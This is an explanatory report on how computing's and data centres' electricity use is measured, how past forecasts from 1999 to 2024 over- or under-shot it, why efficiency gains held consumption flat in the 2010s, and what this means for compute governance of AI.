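# Forecasts of computing's electricity use and what their errors mean for compute governance

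## What counts as computing's electricity use, and how is it measured?

Computers, the networks that link them and the buildings that house the largest of them use about 6% of the world's electricity. Data centres account for about a quarter of this electricity, and artificial intelligence (AI) is increasing their share. A data centre is a building or site that holds servers, storage and network equipment, along with their power supply and cooling. Analysts have forecast computing's electricity use since the late 1990s. Most of the famous forecasts were far too high, and some careful ones failed to foresee the growth that AI brought.

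Utilities plan power stations and lines around such forecasts, so the errors are expensive. Electricity use has lately begun to interest AI governance researchers too. Training the most capable AI models takes so many chips and so much power that some researchers hope to use computing hardware, and perhaps its electricity supply, to see who is building such models and to set limits on them. For that, they need to measure what a single data centre uses today. Those measurements go wrong in different ways from forecasts of what all data centres will use in 2030, though both start from the same few units.

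### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate of electricity use at a moment, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Energy is the total used over time, in gigawatt-hours or terawatt-hours (TWh, a thousand gigawatt-hours). A year has 8,760 hours, so a site that drew a steady 1 GW all year would use 8.76 TWh.

Nameplate capacity is the most power that a site or device is designed to draw, and it is usually well above the average draw. Developers announce data centres in megawatts and gigawatts of capacity, while energy analysts mostly work in terawatt-hours. No fixed factor converts one into the other, as Smith warned in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a set of slides from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which produces the standard American estimates. The latest of these, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and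 colleagues, 2026), estimates that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, an average draw of about 22 GW. It also estimates that data centres use only around half of the grid connection capacity they request, because operators want spare equipment and room for maintenance. On that assumption, the 22 GW average draw corresponds to about 44 GW of connections. Multiplying 44 GW by the hours in a year would give 385 TWh, twice the estimate. The gap is even wider at new sites, which fill with servers gradually and often request too large a connection at first, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body whose figures most of this debate relies on.

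Individual servers also draw less power on average than they are rated for. A server's rated power is roughly the sum of the maximum power each of its parts can draw. Smith and colleagues estimate average power by weighting what the server draws at work and when idle by its utilisation, meaning how hard it works over the year as a share of its maximum. For example, a server rated at 10 kilowatts might draw 7 at work and 2 when idle. At 80% utilisation, which they assume for servers that train AI models, it would average 6 kilowatts. At 20%, which they assume servers answering users' requests will reach by 2030, the same server would average 3 kilowatts and use half as much energy over the year.

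A data centre also uses electricity to run the building. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (2025), servers take about 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre on average, storage about 5%, and network equipment up to 5%. Cooling takes from 7% in an efficient "hyperscale" site, the very large kind run by cloud companies, to over 30% in an inefficient "enterprise" site, where a firm keeps its own machines. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy the data centre uses divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. If the equipment takes 100 gigawatt-hours in a year and cooling and electrical losses take another 45, the PUE is 1.45. This was the US average for 2024 in the Berkeley model, down from 1.55 in 2018. The model's figure for sites that serve AI equipment is 1.145. PUE does not measure how efficiently the equipment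 computes, so a data centre can have a low PUE even if its servers are doing nothing useful.

### Where the sector ends

"Computing" has no agreed boundary. It can include data centres, the networks that carry data between them and their users, devices such as laptops, phones and printers, and cryptocurrency mining. Many analysts leave out mining, although its buildings full of specialised machines look much like data centres from outside. Koomey and Masanet's *Understanding AI Energy Use* (2026) gives approximate shares of world electricity for each part. The Energy Policy Research Foundation quotes the IEA's ranges for 2022, which leave out user devices.

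| | IEA range for 2022 (TWh) | Share of world electricity in 2024, Koomey and Masanet |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 240–340 | 1.5% |
| Data networks | 260–360 | about 1.5% |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 100–150 | 0.5–1% |
| User devices | left out | 2% |
| Total | 600–850 | about 6% |

So "1.5%" and "6%" are both fair answers to a loosely worded question about the same year. The 6% figure is less certain because more than half of it rests on assumptions. Koomey and Masanet had no new figure for networks in 2024, so they assumed that networks used as much electricity as data centres. For user devices, they carried forward the share for 2020. Mytton, in *How much energy do data centers use?*, also found nothing newer for networks than the IEA's range for 2022.

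Comparing estimates with different boundaries can make consumption appear to fall when it rose. The IEA (2024) estimated that "data centres, cryptocurrencies, and artificial intelligence" used about 460 TWh in 2022. A year later, the IEA estimated that data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, after growth of 12% a year. The second figure is lower because it covers less. At that growth rate, data centres would have used about 330 TWh in 2022, some 130 TWh less than the earlier figure. That gap falls within the IEA's own range for cryptocurrency in 2022, which was 100 to 150 TWh.

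AI's electricity use is harder to separate out than any of these, because AI shares buildings, and sometimes machines, with other computing. Some analysts count only Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). Others count all AI accelerators, which are chips designed for the calculations AI models need, and some add a share of ordinary processors. Analysts have not agreed how to treat a phone that runs a small model by itself.

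### Why even the past is an estimate

Each data centre has a meter, but no one adds the readings into a world total. Governments publish little data, though reporting laws have begun to change this in some places. Analysts therefore have to estimate the "actual" figure much as they would a forecast, using better but still incomplete data.

The Berkeley estimate for the United States comes from a bottom-up model, which multiplies counts of equipment by the electricity each piece uses. The researchers estimate the stock of machines in use from the number of servers and AI chips shipped each year and an assumed lifetime (five years for AI servers). They multiply the number of each type of machine by its average power draw, add storage and network equipment, and multiply the total by PUE. The counts come from market research firms, which partly infer them by dividing estimated sales revenue by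 an average price. For chips that companies such as Google design for their own use, the researchers had only a world total, and they assigned all of it to the United States although they knew that some of those chips were elsewhere. They had earlier assumed 40% utilisation for servers that answer users' requests, but industry experts told them this was far too high, and they cut it to a level that reaches only 20% by 2030. They acknowledge that verifiable data are lacking for both assumptions.

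Revisions like these change the estimates for past years. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Berkeley Lab Report Evaluates Increase in Electricity Demand from Data Centers* gave 176 TWh for 2023. The 2026 update shows consumption growing by 14% to 192 TWh in 2024, which implies about 168 TWh for 2023. The difference comes mainly from lower reported shipments of GPUs and new assumptions about how servers run. A forecast of 168 TWh for 2023 would have looked about 5% too low in 2024 and correct two years later. Careful estimates of the same year also differ. For the United States in 2024, the IEA estimates around 180 TWh and Berkeley Lab 192 TWh. These differences are too small to excuse a forecast that was off by a factor of five, but they mean that a forecast within 5 or 10% of an estimate should not be counted as a miss.

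### Three routes to one number

*Data Centre Energy Use* (Kamiya and Coroamă, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to estimate data centres' global electricity use in a single year. It reviews more than 100 publications and, using three methods, concludes that data centres used 300 to 380 TWh in 2023, excluding cryptocurrency.

They started with existing global studies, and the ones whose methods they rated highest gave estimates from 210 to 440 TWh, with central estimates averaging 335. They then added up estimates from regional and national studies: 125 to 200 TWh for North America, 105 to 180 for Asia and the Pacific, 55 to 80 for Europe and 5 to 10 for everywhere else. The total was 290 to 470 TWh, with a best guess of 360.

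The third method used the accounts of 60 large operators, and it is the most instructive because each step can be followed. These companies used about 320 TWh in 2023, but that includes offices, shops, warehouses and telephone networks. Few of them report data centres separately, and among those that do the share varies a lot, from 98% of the company's electricity at Meta to 67% at Apple. Kamiya and Coroamă estimated the missing figures from other data, such as emissions and water use, and arrived at about 200 TWh for the 60 companies' data centres. They then assumed that these companies hold between 70 and 90% of the market for hyperscale and "colocation" sites (the latter rent space to other firms' machines), which raises the figure to between 220 and 285 TWh. For enterprise data centres they added 71 TWh from a global model of 2018, assuming that nothing had changed since, and they allowed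 10 to 20 TWh for the remainder, which brings the total to between 300 and 380 TWh.

The central values of the three routes lie within 25 TWh of one another, which is encouraging. The paper calls the routes "largely independent", which seems slightly overstated. The regional studies partly overlap with the global ones, and the 71 TWh in the company route comes from the same literature. If that literature omits something, such as small server rooms that nobody surveys, all three routes could omit it too. Still, company accounts and shipment counts are different kinds of evidence, and a large error would have to affect both. The IEA's later figures of 415 TWh in 2024 and 12% annual growth also fit, since they imply about 370 TWh in 2023.

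The estimates still differ by 80 TWh, even though they cover a year that had already ended. That is about as much electricity as nine 1 GW sites would use in a year of running continuously at full power. An estimate of the world total can show whether a forecast was roughly right, but it is far too coarse to show whether any particular site exists.

### Current levels

The IEA estimates that data centres worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. Consumption in AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. World electricity consumption was 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres used about 1.7% of it.

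*Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, 2026) reports that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, which was 4.7% of national consumption and roughly three times the world share. Berkeley's figures for 2025 show a further rise of 22%, to about 234 TWh, though part of that is projected because the shipment data stopped in the third quarter. Demand is also so concentrated that it can strain a local grid even when the world total looks modest. Kamiya and Coroamă report that data centres use more than a fifth of all electricity in Ireland and in Virginia.

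### From electricity to compute governance

People who want to regulate AI care more about computing than about electricity. They count computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), where one FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP is a total, like energy, while a chip's speed, in FLOP per second, is a rate, like power. The energy used equals the number of computations times the electricity each one takes. Koomey uses this identity to explain why computing can grow fast while electricity use does not, since the electricity per computation can fall as quickly as the number of computations rises. The identity also means that an electricity reading alone is not enough to work out the amount of computing.

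AI models use computing for training and inference. In training, a model works through large amounts of data and adjusts its internal parameters until it performs well. In inference, the finished model runs, for instance to answer a question. One answer takes far less energy than a training run, but inference continues for as long as the model is in use. Kamiya and Coroamă cite 2022 papers with company data from Google and Meta, in which training accounted for 20 to 40% of the energy used for machine learning and inference for 60 to 70%.

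Much proposed regulation nonetheless applies to training, especially frontier training, the training of the most capable models of the day. A common tool is the compute threshold, an amount of computing, measured in FLOP, above which a legal or treaty duty begins, such as a duty to notify a regulator. These thresholds are a form of compute governance, which means monitoring or regulating AI through chips, data centres and computing capacity.

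In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that governments could use control over computing hardware to see who is developing advanced AI, steer computing towards beneficial uses and enforce rules. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to control, whereas hardware is physical, and the argument relies on four of its properties. It is detectable, because advanced AI takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres that draw a lot of power. It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to hand over chips. It is quantifiable, because chips and operations can be counted. Its supply chain is concentrated, with a handful of firms dominating the design of AI chips, their manufacture and the machines that print them.

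Electricity is relevant to only one part of this argument, detectability. The paper's proposals for counting computing and denying access to it rely mostly on chips and cloud providers, such as a registry of AI chips or a duty on cloud companies to report large training runs. The paper also acknowledges the weaknesses of this approach. Better algorithms and hardware keep lowering the computing needed for a given capability, some dangerous models need little computing, and developers who want to avoid the rules have reason to hide or move. Monitoring can also expose trade secrets and private data, so the paper recommends excluding small-scale and non-AI computing.

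## What did earlier forecasts predict, and what happened?

### Half the grid within a decade

The most famous forecast of computing's electricity use appeared in *Forbes* in May 1999. Peter Huber and Mark Mills estimated that the Internet already used 290 TWh a year, or 8% of US electricity. Adding stand-alone computers and the power needed to make chips and machines brought their total to 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that half the grid "will be powering the digital-Internet economy within the next decade", and they argued that the country would have to dig more coal.

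Amory Lovins, an advocate of energy efficiency at the Rocky Mountain Institute, could not reconstruct the numbers and asked Mills for his calculations. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) contains both the article and their dispute over it, so readers can follow some of the arithmetic. Huber and Mills assumed that a typical PC and its peripherals drew 1,000 watts and that its owner spent 12 hours a week online, which makes about 620 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year. They used 1,000 kWh, saying that business use was almost certainly higher, and then added the routers, servers and hubs behind each desk. Their 290 TWh works out to 2,900 kWh for each of the 100 million machines they counted on the Internet.

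Bruce Nordman and Alan Meier of Berkeley Lab replied in a letter to *Forbes*, co-signed by people from the electronics industry and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They wrote that a PC and monitor drew about 150 watts and that the article had counted twice as many business PCs as existed. An office PC with its monitor and printer averaged 60 watts over a year, or about 530 kWh. Huber and Mills's estimate for an office machine was therefore too high by a factor of only about two. Most of the excess must have come from the equipment that users don't see, which Mills later told Congress made up over three-quarters of the Internet's consumption.

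Koomey and colleagues at Berkeley Lab checked each of Mills's assumptions in *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999), a memo on the longer report behind the article. Replacing the assumptions with measured data cut the estimate of the Internet's consumption by a factor of about eight, which would make it roughly 1% of US electricity. The following year, in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, Koomey (2000) estimated that all office, telecommunications and network equipment, including its manufacture, used about 3%, compared with Mills's 13%. He also noted that total electricity sales had grown by 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 and by only 2.1% a year since, although the Internet had spread in those later years. A new use that consumed 8% of the supply should have made sales grow faster.

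Mills answered before Congress in February 2000 that most of the Internet's hardware was counted in government statistics under a category of commercial electricity use called "other", which had passed 300 TWh. Koomey replied that just under two-thirds of that category was an accounting correction that made two sets of official totals agree, and that the rest included medical equipment and service stations. His reply seems decisive, because what remained was too small to include the missing equipment.

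The figure spread anyway. Bryce, writing in the trade magazine *Interactive Week*, traced it through investment banks' reports and gas companies' projections to George W. Bush, who repeated the 8% in a campaign speech in Michigan. The 8% described electricity use at the time, so a reader could have checked it against meter readings in 1999, but nobody could check the claim about half the grid for another ten years.

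NASEO (2026), the association of US state energy officials, compares the forecast with data centres' share of US electricity in 2010, about 2%, which makes it 25 times too high. That overstates the error, because Huber and Mills were also counting PCs and networks. If data centres were a quarter of computing's electricity use in 2010, as they are worldwide now, all of computing took about 8% of US electricity. Adding the growth in data centres from 2000 to 2010 to Koomey's 3% for 2000 gives a figure nearer 4%. On these estimates, the forecast was between 6 and 12 times too high. Huber and Mills's figure of 13% for 1999 was already about four times too high, so they misjudged computing's electricity use at the time by more than they misjudged its growth. Data centres' share of US electricity did more than double between 2000 and 2010.

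### The 2007 report to Congress

That growth worried Congress, which asked the EPA for a study. In *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency*, Brown, Masanet and colleagues (2007) estimated that US data centres used 61 TWh in 2006, or 1.5% of the country's electricity, more than double what they used in 2000. They used a bottom-up model and projected only five years ahead because forecasts of equipment shipments went no further.

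The forecast gave five scenarios for 2011. The highest, "historical trends", assumed that consumption would keep growing as it had from 2000 to 2006, with no further gains in efficiency. Under "current efficiency trends", which included efficiency improvements already under way, consumption would nearly double to more than 100 TWh. The other three scenarios assumed further efforts to save electricity. By 2011, better operation of existing equipment would save 23 TWh a year, widespread use of current best practice would save 60 TWh, and the most efficient technology available would save 74 TWh. With best practice, data centres would use less electricity in 2011 than in 2006.

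The report's scenarios included both rising and falling consumption, but the trade press mostly reported only one. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency Issues Its Final Report* told engineers that consumption "is expected to almost double again", without mentioning what would have to stay the same for that to happen. According to Electronics Cooling, another trade magazine, the media and various analysts went further and used the highest scenario, which Brown and colleagues had included to show what would happen if efficiency did not improve. Mission Critical, a magazine for data centre operators, later described many articles that extrapolated from the report and put data centres' share of US electricity use at 3 to 5% or more.

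Koomey (2011), in *Growth in Data Center Electricity Use 2005 to 2010*, checked the projection. He calculated that the expectations of 2007 implied 108 TWh for 2010. Replacing the forecast number of servers with a newer count, he estimated 67 to 86 TWh, or 1.7 to 2.2% of US electricity. The upper bound assumes that electricity use per server kept growing at its old rate, and the lower bound assumes that it had not grown since 2005.

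Most of the difference arose because organisations bought fewer servers than expected. In 2007 the market research firm IDC forecast that the United States would have 15.4 million ordinary "volume" servers by 2010, but it had about 11.5 million. The 2008 financial crisis reduced purchases, and virtualisation, which lets one physical machine do the work of several, reduced the need for them. Koomey's range overlapped the EPA's "improved operation" scenario, but he called this a coincidence because the improvements assumed in that scenario were not the main reason for the lower figure.

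Berkeley Lab's next national study, published in 2016, implied about 67 TWh for 2010, the bottom of Koomey's range. By that estimate, the "current efficiency trends" scenario was 60% too high after three years. This was a substantial error, though much smaller than the one in the *Forbes* article, and the scenario came with a warning that its estimates were approximate.

### Alarms about data traffic and Bitcoin

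Three studies from the following decade overshot by much more. For data centres worldwide in 2020, Andrae and Edler (2015) gave scenarios from 345 to 1,200 TWh, and Belkhir and Elmeligi (2018) expected 990 TWh. As late as 2019, the Shift Project, a French think tank, projected 650 to 900 TWh. The IEA later estimated 2020 use at 200 to 250 TWh, according to Kamiya and Coroamă, who collected these figures. The media widely cited these studies' worst cases for 2030 and 2040, although Andrae and Edler's worst case of 8,000 TWh in 2030 was one of three scenarios, and their "expected" case was about 3,000 TWh.

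Bitcoin caused a briefer and more extreme alarm. Bitcoin "mining" uses computers to guess the answer to a numerical puzzle, and it consumes more electricity as the price of a coin rises and more miners join. In December 2017, as the price soared, *Newsweek* reported that mining was on track to consume all of the world's energy by 2020. A year later, Mora and colleagues calculated in *Nature Climate Change* that Bitcoin's emissions alone could push global warming above 2°C within three decades if Bitcoin spread as fast as other widely adopted technologies had. The paper's title did not mention that condition.

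The IEA estimates that all cryptocurrencies together used 100 to 150 TWh in 2022, about half a percent of the world's electricity and a smaller share of its energy. The *Newsweek* forecast was therefore too high by a factor of well over 100. But a forecast made in 2016 would probably have missed Bitcoin altogether, and 100 TWh is a large amount to leave out. *Internet Energy Analysis Pitfalls* (Tasoff, 2021) reported Masanet and Koomey's view that few people could have predicted, five years earlier, how much processing power would go into Bitcoin. They also cautioned against extrapolating such early growth far into the future. Doing so at the end of 2017 would have had Bitcoin using all the world's energy.

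### Forecasts that were too low

By 2016, earlier overestimates and recent data both made a low forecast seem sensible. The electricity use of US data centres had grown by nearly 90% from 2000 to 2005, 24% from 2005 to 2010 and only 4% from 2010 to 2014. Announcing the new national study, Berkeley Lab (2016) projected that growth would stay low through 2020 while the number of servers rose to 40% above its 2010 level. Koomey's *Surprise!: US data center electricity use has been growing slowly for years* gave the study's central figures as 70 TWh in 2014 and about 73 TWh in 2020. The study's other scenarios, which assumed more efficiency, were lower.

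Growth resumed almost immediately. According to the lab's 2024 report, which Smith co-wrote, US data centres used about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. If their use grew after 2018 by 7% a year, the average rate of the previous four years, it would have reached 87 TWh in 2020. At 18% a year, the average for the following five years, it would have reached 106 TWh. The true figure is probably between the two, so the 2016 projection was probably 15 to 30% too low.

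Two errors partly cancelled out in that result: Berkeley Lab now thinks it overestimated consumption in 2014, and it underestimated the growth that followed. About a third of the correction to the 2014 figure comes from the servers. More of them than the lab had assumed were still in small, lightly used server rooms, and it had assigned some very large machines an implausibly high wattage. A lower estimate of the average PUE also reduced the total. Growth is the better test of the projection. The lab expected consumption to rise by 3 TWh between 2014 and 2020, but on its later figures the increase was roughly 27 to 46 TWh, about ten times as much or more.

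The projection stopped at 2020, so it cannot strictly be scored for 2023. Extending it to that year gives about 75 TWh. The lab's most recent figures imply 168 TWh, more than twice as much.

The rise of AI, which the lab says its 2016 scenarios did not capture, explains only part of the gap. Servers with AI accelerators used less than 2 TWh in 2017 and more than 40 TWh in 2023. Including cooling and other overheads at the national average, the 2023 figure is about 56 TWh, roughly half of the growth in data centres' electricity use since 2014. Conventional servers doubled their consumption over those nine years, from about 30 TWh to nearly 60 TWh. Without any AI servers, US data centres would still have used around 120 TWh in 2023. The 2016 report projected that the efficiency gains of the early 2010s would keep offsetting the growth in ordinary computing, but after 2016 they no longer did.

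Kamiya and Coroamă list several forecasts of world data-centre consumption from around 2020 that also proved too low. Andrae, whose 2015 forecast with Edler had been very high, revised his assumptions, and by 2020 his "expected" case for 2025 was 412 TWh. Koot and Wijnhoven (2021), at the University of Twente, projected 260 to 360 TWh for the same year. The IEA now puts 2025 consumption at 485 TWh. In 2020 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, published a projection of 411 TWh for 2030, which it took from another of Andrae's revisions. Data centres had passed that level by 2024. These forecasts drew far less attention than the high ones, perhaps because figures close to current consumption were less newsworthy.

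The IEA did better with a short horizon. In 2017, it used an extended version of Berkeley Lab's model to project worldwide use of 200 TWh in 2020. That was about 10% below the middle of the range it later estimated, a difference too small to count as a miss.

### The IEA's range for 2026

In January 2024 the IEA projected that data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies would together use between 620 and 1,050 TWh in 2026. That year is now ending, but a full count will take some time.

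The IEA's newer data centre figures leave out cryptocurrency, so it has to be added back. If data centres grew from 485 TWh in 2025 by 12 to 17%, in line with recent years, they used about 545 to 565 TWh in 2026. Adding the IEA's 100 to 150 TWh for cryptocurrency gives 645 to 715 TWh, which is within the range but near the bottom. The cryptocurrency figure is the weak point because it dates from 2022. Koomey and Masanet's highest estimate of cryptocurrency's share in 2024, 1% of world electricity, would be about 285 TWh and would raise the total to around 850 TWh.

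The upper end of the range is out of reach on either assumption. Even if cryptocurrency used 285 TWh, data centres' electricity use would have had to grow by almost 60% in a single year to bring the total to 1,050 TWh. The upper end was about 50% too high after two years. However, it was the highest of a set of scenarios, and the IEA never presented it as the most likely outcome.

Later in 2024 the same agency erred in the other direction, with a projection that was too low. According to Kamiya and Coroamă, its *World Energy Outlook* projected that data centres alone would use 515 TWh in 2030, with a range of 405 to 685 TWh. By 2025 their use was already within 30 TWh of the central figure, and growth above about 6% in 2026 would have taken it past that figure four years early.

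### The size and direction of the errors

The table lists the forecasts that can already be scored, in order of date. It leaves out the warning by Mora and colleagues, which covers three decades, and the IEA's projection of 515 TWh for 2030, which data centres' use had not yet passed in 2025. The ratio is the forecast divided by the later estimate, or by its midpoint if it is a range, so a ratio above 1 means the forecast was too high. Amounts are in TWh a year unless the table gives a share.

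| Forecaster and subject | Made | Target year | Forecast | Best later estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and Mills, US digital economy | 1999 | 2009 | 50% of electricity | roughly 4–8% | about 8 |
| Brown and colleagues, US data centres, current efficiency trends | 2007 | 2010 | 108 | 67 | 1.6 |
| Andrae and Edler, world data centres | 2015 | 2020 | 345–1,200 | 200–250 | 1.5–5.3 |
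| Berkeley Lab, US data centres | 2016 | 2020 | 73 | roughly 87–106 | 0.75 |
| IEA, world data centres | 2017 | 2020 | 200 | 200–250 | 0.9 |
| *Newsweek*, Bitcoin | 2017 | 2020 | all the world's energy | under 1% of electricity | over 100 |
| Belkhir and Elmeligi, world data centres | 2018 | 2020 | 990 | 200–250 | 4.4 |
| Shift Project, world data centres | 2019 | 2020 | 650–900 | 200–250 | 2.9–4.0 |
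| Andrae, world data centres, expected case | 2020 | 2025 | 412 | 485 | 0.85 |
| ITU, world data centres | 2020 | 2030 | 411 | already 485 in 2025 | below 0.85 |
| Koot and Wijnhoven, world data centres | 2021 | 2025 | 260–360 | 485 | 0.5–0.7 |
| IEA, world data centres and cryptocurrency | 2024 | 2026 | 620–1,050 | roughly 645–715 | 0.9–1.5 |

Six of the twelve forecasts were too high and four were too low, while the IEA's two either came close or gave a range that contained the likely result. These counts deserve little weight, because the list includes only forecasts that somebody thought worth remembering or checking, and extreme ones are easier to remember. The sizes of the errors are more informative. The worst overestimates were too high by a factor of four or more, and the worst underestimate was too low by a factor of about two.

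The comparison is less one-sided in terawatt-hours. The 2007 scenario exceeded the later estimate by about 41 TWh. The flat trend of 2016, extended to 2023, would have fallen short by more than 90 TWh because the sector had grown so much. A utility relying on each in turn would have had more trouble with the second.

Forecasters mostly erred by assuming that recent trends would continue. Huber and Mills wrote during the Internet boom, and Brown and colleagues wrote after consumption had doubled in about five years, and both forecasts were too high. Berkeley Lab in 2016, and Andrae and the ITU in 2020, had seen flat consumption in the 2010s, and their forecasts were too low. The high forecasts of 2015 to 2019 are exceptions, because the forecasters wrote during the flat period but did not believe consumption was flat. Belkhir and Elmeligi, for instance, took an estimate for 2008 and raised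 it by 12% a year, which was far too fast for the 2010s but matches the average growth that the IEA has reported for more recent years.

Forecast errors grow with the horizon if the starting point is sound. Berkeley Lab's 2016 projection was about 5% too low for 2018 and about 25% too low for 2020. Extended to 2023, it would have been 55% too low. Across the whole table, though, the horizon explains little of the error. The Shift Project looked only one year ahead and was three to four times too high, because its starting figure for 2017 (559 to 593 TWh) was already nearly three times other researchers' estimates. The quickest way to check a new forecast is therefore to compare its figure for the current year with other estimates.

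Kamiya and Coroamă advise modellers to avoid projecting more than five years ahead, and Masanet, whom Tasoff interviewed, would trust such projections for only a few years. Even these limits may be too long, because the forecasts built on careful counts of equipment ranged from 25% too low to 60% too high after three or four years.

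## Why did electricity use barely grow while computing multiplied?

Computing's total electricity use equals the amount of computing service multiplied by its energy intensity, which is the electricity used per unit of service. If service grows by 26% in a year and intensity falls by 20%, electricity use grows by only about 1%.

Data centres worldwide used 6% more electricity in 2018 than in 2010, up from 194 to 205 TWh, while the number of "compute instances" (virtual machines running on physical hardware) rose 6.5-fold. These estimates come from *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020), as summarised by co-author Koomey in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020). Electricity use per instance therefore fell by about 84%, or 20% a year. If it had stayed at its 2010 level, data centres would have used about 1,260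 TWh in 2018, close to the 1,200 TWh in Andrae and Edler's highest scenario for 2020.

An instance is an imprecise unit because one may do far more calculation than another. If the average instance did more calculation in 2018 than in 2010, electricity use per calculation fell by even more than 20% a year.

### Where the savings came from

The figures in Koomey's summary are enough for a rough account of the total.

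| Factor | Change from 2010 to 2018 |
|---|---|
| Compute instances | × 6.5 |
| Servers per instance | × 0.2 |
| Equipment electricity per server, including storage and networks | × 1.08 |
| PUE | × 0.75 |
| Total electricity | × 1.06 |

The 1.08 follows from the other figures. It means equipment electricity per server hardly changed, and most of the saving came from needing far fewer servers for each job.

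Better chips still account for much of the saving. Koomey reports that servers' energy intensity fell by a factor of four. Manufacturers mostly used this gain to make servers faster at similar power, and a faster server can run more instances. The fourfold drop in energy intensity therefore overlaps with the fivefold drop in servers per instance, and multiplying them would count some of the saving twice.

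### Better chips

A chip uses energy when its transistors switch on and off. The energy used each time is proportional to the transistor's capacitance (how much charge it stores at a given voltage) and to the square of the voltage. For about three decades, chipmakers reduced transistor size and voltage together. If a new generation shrank every dimension by a factor of 1.4, capacitance and voltage fell by the same factor, so switching a transistor took 1.4³, or about 2.7, times less energy. The transistors also switched 1.4 times faster and twice as many fitted into the same area, so the power per square millimetre stayed constant.

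Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described this pattern in 1974, and it broke down in the mid-2000s. Transistors at very low voltages leak too much current when they are off, so chipmakers could no longer lower the voltage much. After that, each generation of shrinking cut switching energy by a factor closer to 1.4 than 2.7. Raising speeds as before would have overheated the chips, so manufacturers put several processor cores on each chip instead.

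Koomey's best-known finding is that computations per joule (a joule is one watt for one second) doubled about every year and a half from the 1940s. After 2000, the doubling time for chips at full load lengthened to more than two and a half years. The servers in data centres improved more slowly still, with a fourfold gain in eight years, or one doubling every four. Computing service was doubling every three years, so better chips alone could not have kept electricity use flat.

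Storage efficiency improved faster. A spinning disk draws roughly the same power however much data it holds, so electricity use per terabyte falls as manufacturers fit more data onto each disk. It fell almost tenfold from 2010 to 2018, but installed capacity grew 26-fold, so the total electricity used for storage still rose.

### Fewer idle servers

In the 2024 Berkeley Lab report, Smith and her co-authors assume that an ordinary server drew 51% of its maximum power when idle in 2014 and 36% in 2023. The change matters most for servers that do little work. Smith's team assumes that servers in small server rooms ran at 11% of capacity in 2014, and at that level the lower idle power cuts a server's electricity use by about 24%.

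Virtualisation saves more because it lets operators switch machines off. Suppose five servers each run at 10% of capacity and idle at 51% of maximum power. Each averages 56% of its maximum power, so together they draw 2.8 times the maximum of one server. If virtualisation puts all five jobs on one server, it runs at 50% of capacity and draws about 76% of its maximum power, so the same work takes 73% less electricity.

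### Cooling and the move to large sites

PUEs of 2 to 3 were common when Berkeley Lab wrote its 2007 report (Shehabi, 2025, *2024 U.S. Data Center Energy Use Report*), which means that cooling and electrical losses took one to two times as much electricity as the computers. Some of that electricity was wasted. Smith and her co-authors describe air conditioners in the same room "fighting" each other, with some adding moisture to the air while others removed it.

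Operators of large data centers cut the electricity used for cooling by letting their machines run warmer, so that outside air or evaporating water could do most of the cooling without compressors. They also bought more efficient backup power systems, which deliver 90 to 99% of the electricity they receive, compared with 77 to 85% for those in the smallest server rooms.

The average PUE also fell because work moved to these large sites. Smith and her co-authors estimate that hyperscale and colocation sites held 20% of US servers in 2014, 57% in 2020 and 74% in 2023. They assume hyperscale servers ran at 45% of capacity in 2014, about four times the level in small server rooms. Moving a job from a small server room to identical machines at a hyperscale site would have cut its server electricity by about two-thirds, before any saving on cooling.

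This migration also explains why the growth of cloud companies misled people. Tasoff reports Masanet's point that as cloud companies used more electricity, traditional data centres used less, which limited growth in the total.

### Gains that run out

Several of these savings have a limit. PUE, for example, cannot fall below 1. A site that goes from 2 to 1.5 saves a quarter of its electricity, but one already at 1.145, the US average for sites serving AI equipment, could save at most 13%. Smith and colleagues expect that average to fall only to 1.136 by 2030, a saving of less than 1%. PUE also doesn't measure growth, so an operator can keep expanding while its average PUE stays level or falls, as *The Fallacy of Sustainable Generative AI* (2026) points out.

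Idle power has less room to fall too. In the 2024 Berkeley model, ordinary servers idled at 27% of maximum power by 2028, but the 2026 update set a floor of 30%. Efficient servers in one benchmark database have idled at 20 to 25% in recent years, with no further improvement. Virtualisation stops saving electricity once the remaining servers are busy, and operators need some spare capacity for peaks in demand. Moving a job out of a server room saves electricity only once. Only improvements in chips, storage and software can continue year after year, and chip improvements began to slow before 2010.

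When Masanet and his colleagues published their result, they warned that efficiency gains might not keep offsetting growth in computing. Koomey wrote in his summary that existing technology could hold electricity use roughly constant for one more doubling of service. At the pace of 2010 to 2018, that doubling would have taken until about 2021. According to *The World's Data Plan* (Tasoff, 2020), Masanet expected the remaining efficiency potential to last "several more years" and thought electricity use might rise sharply later in the decade. In *How much energy do data centers really use?*, Masanet and Lei (2020) named AI as a kind of computing that might outpace the efficiency gains.

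### Why growth resumed

By Berkeley Lab's later estimates, data centres' electricity use in the United States had already started growing again in 2017. Worldwide, IEA figures reproduced in *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) show data centres' workloads rising from 180 million in 2015 to 800 million in 2022, while their electricity use rose from 200 TWh to between 240 and 340 TWh. Workloads therefore grew by about 24% a year, slightly more slowly than in 2010 to 2018, but electricity use per workload fell by only 13 to 17% a year, compared with 20% in the earlier period. On these figures, electricity use grew because efficiency gains slowed, not because demand accelerated.

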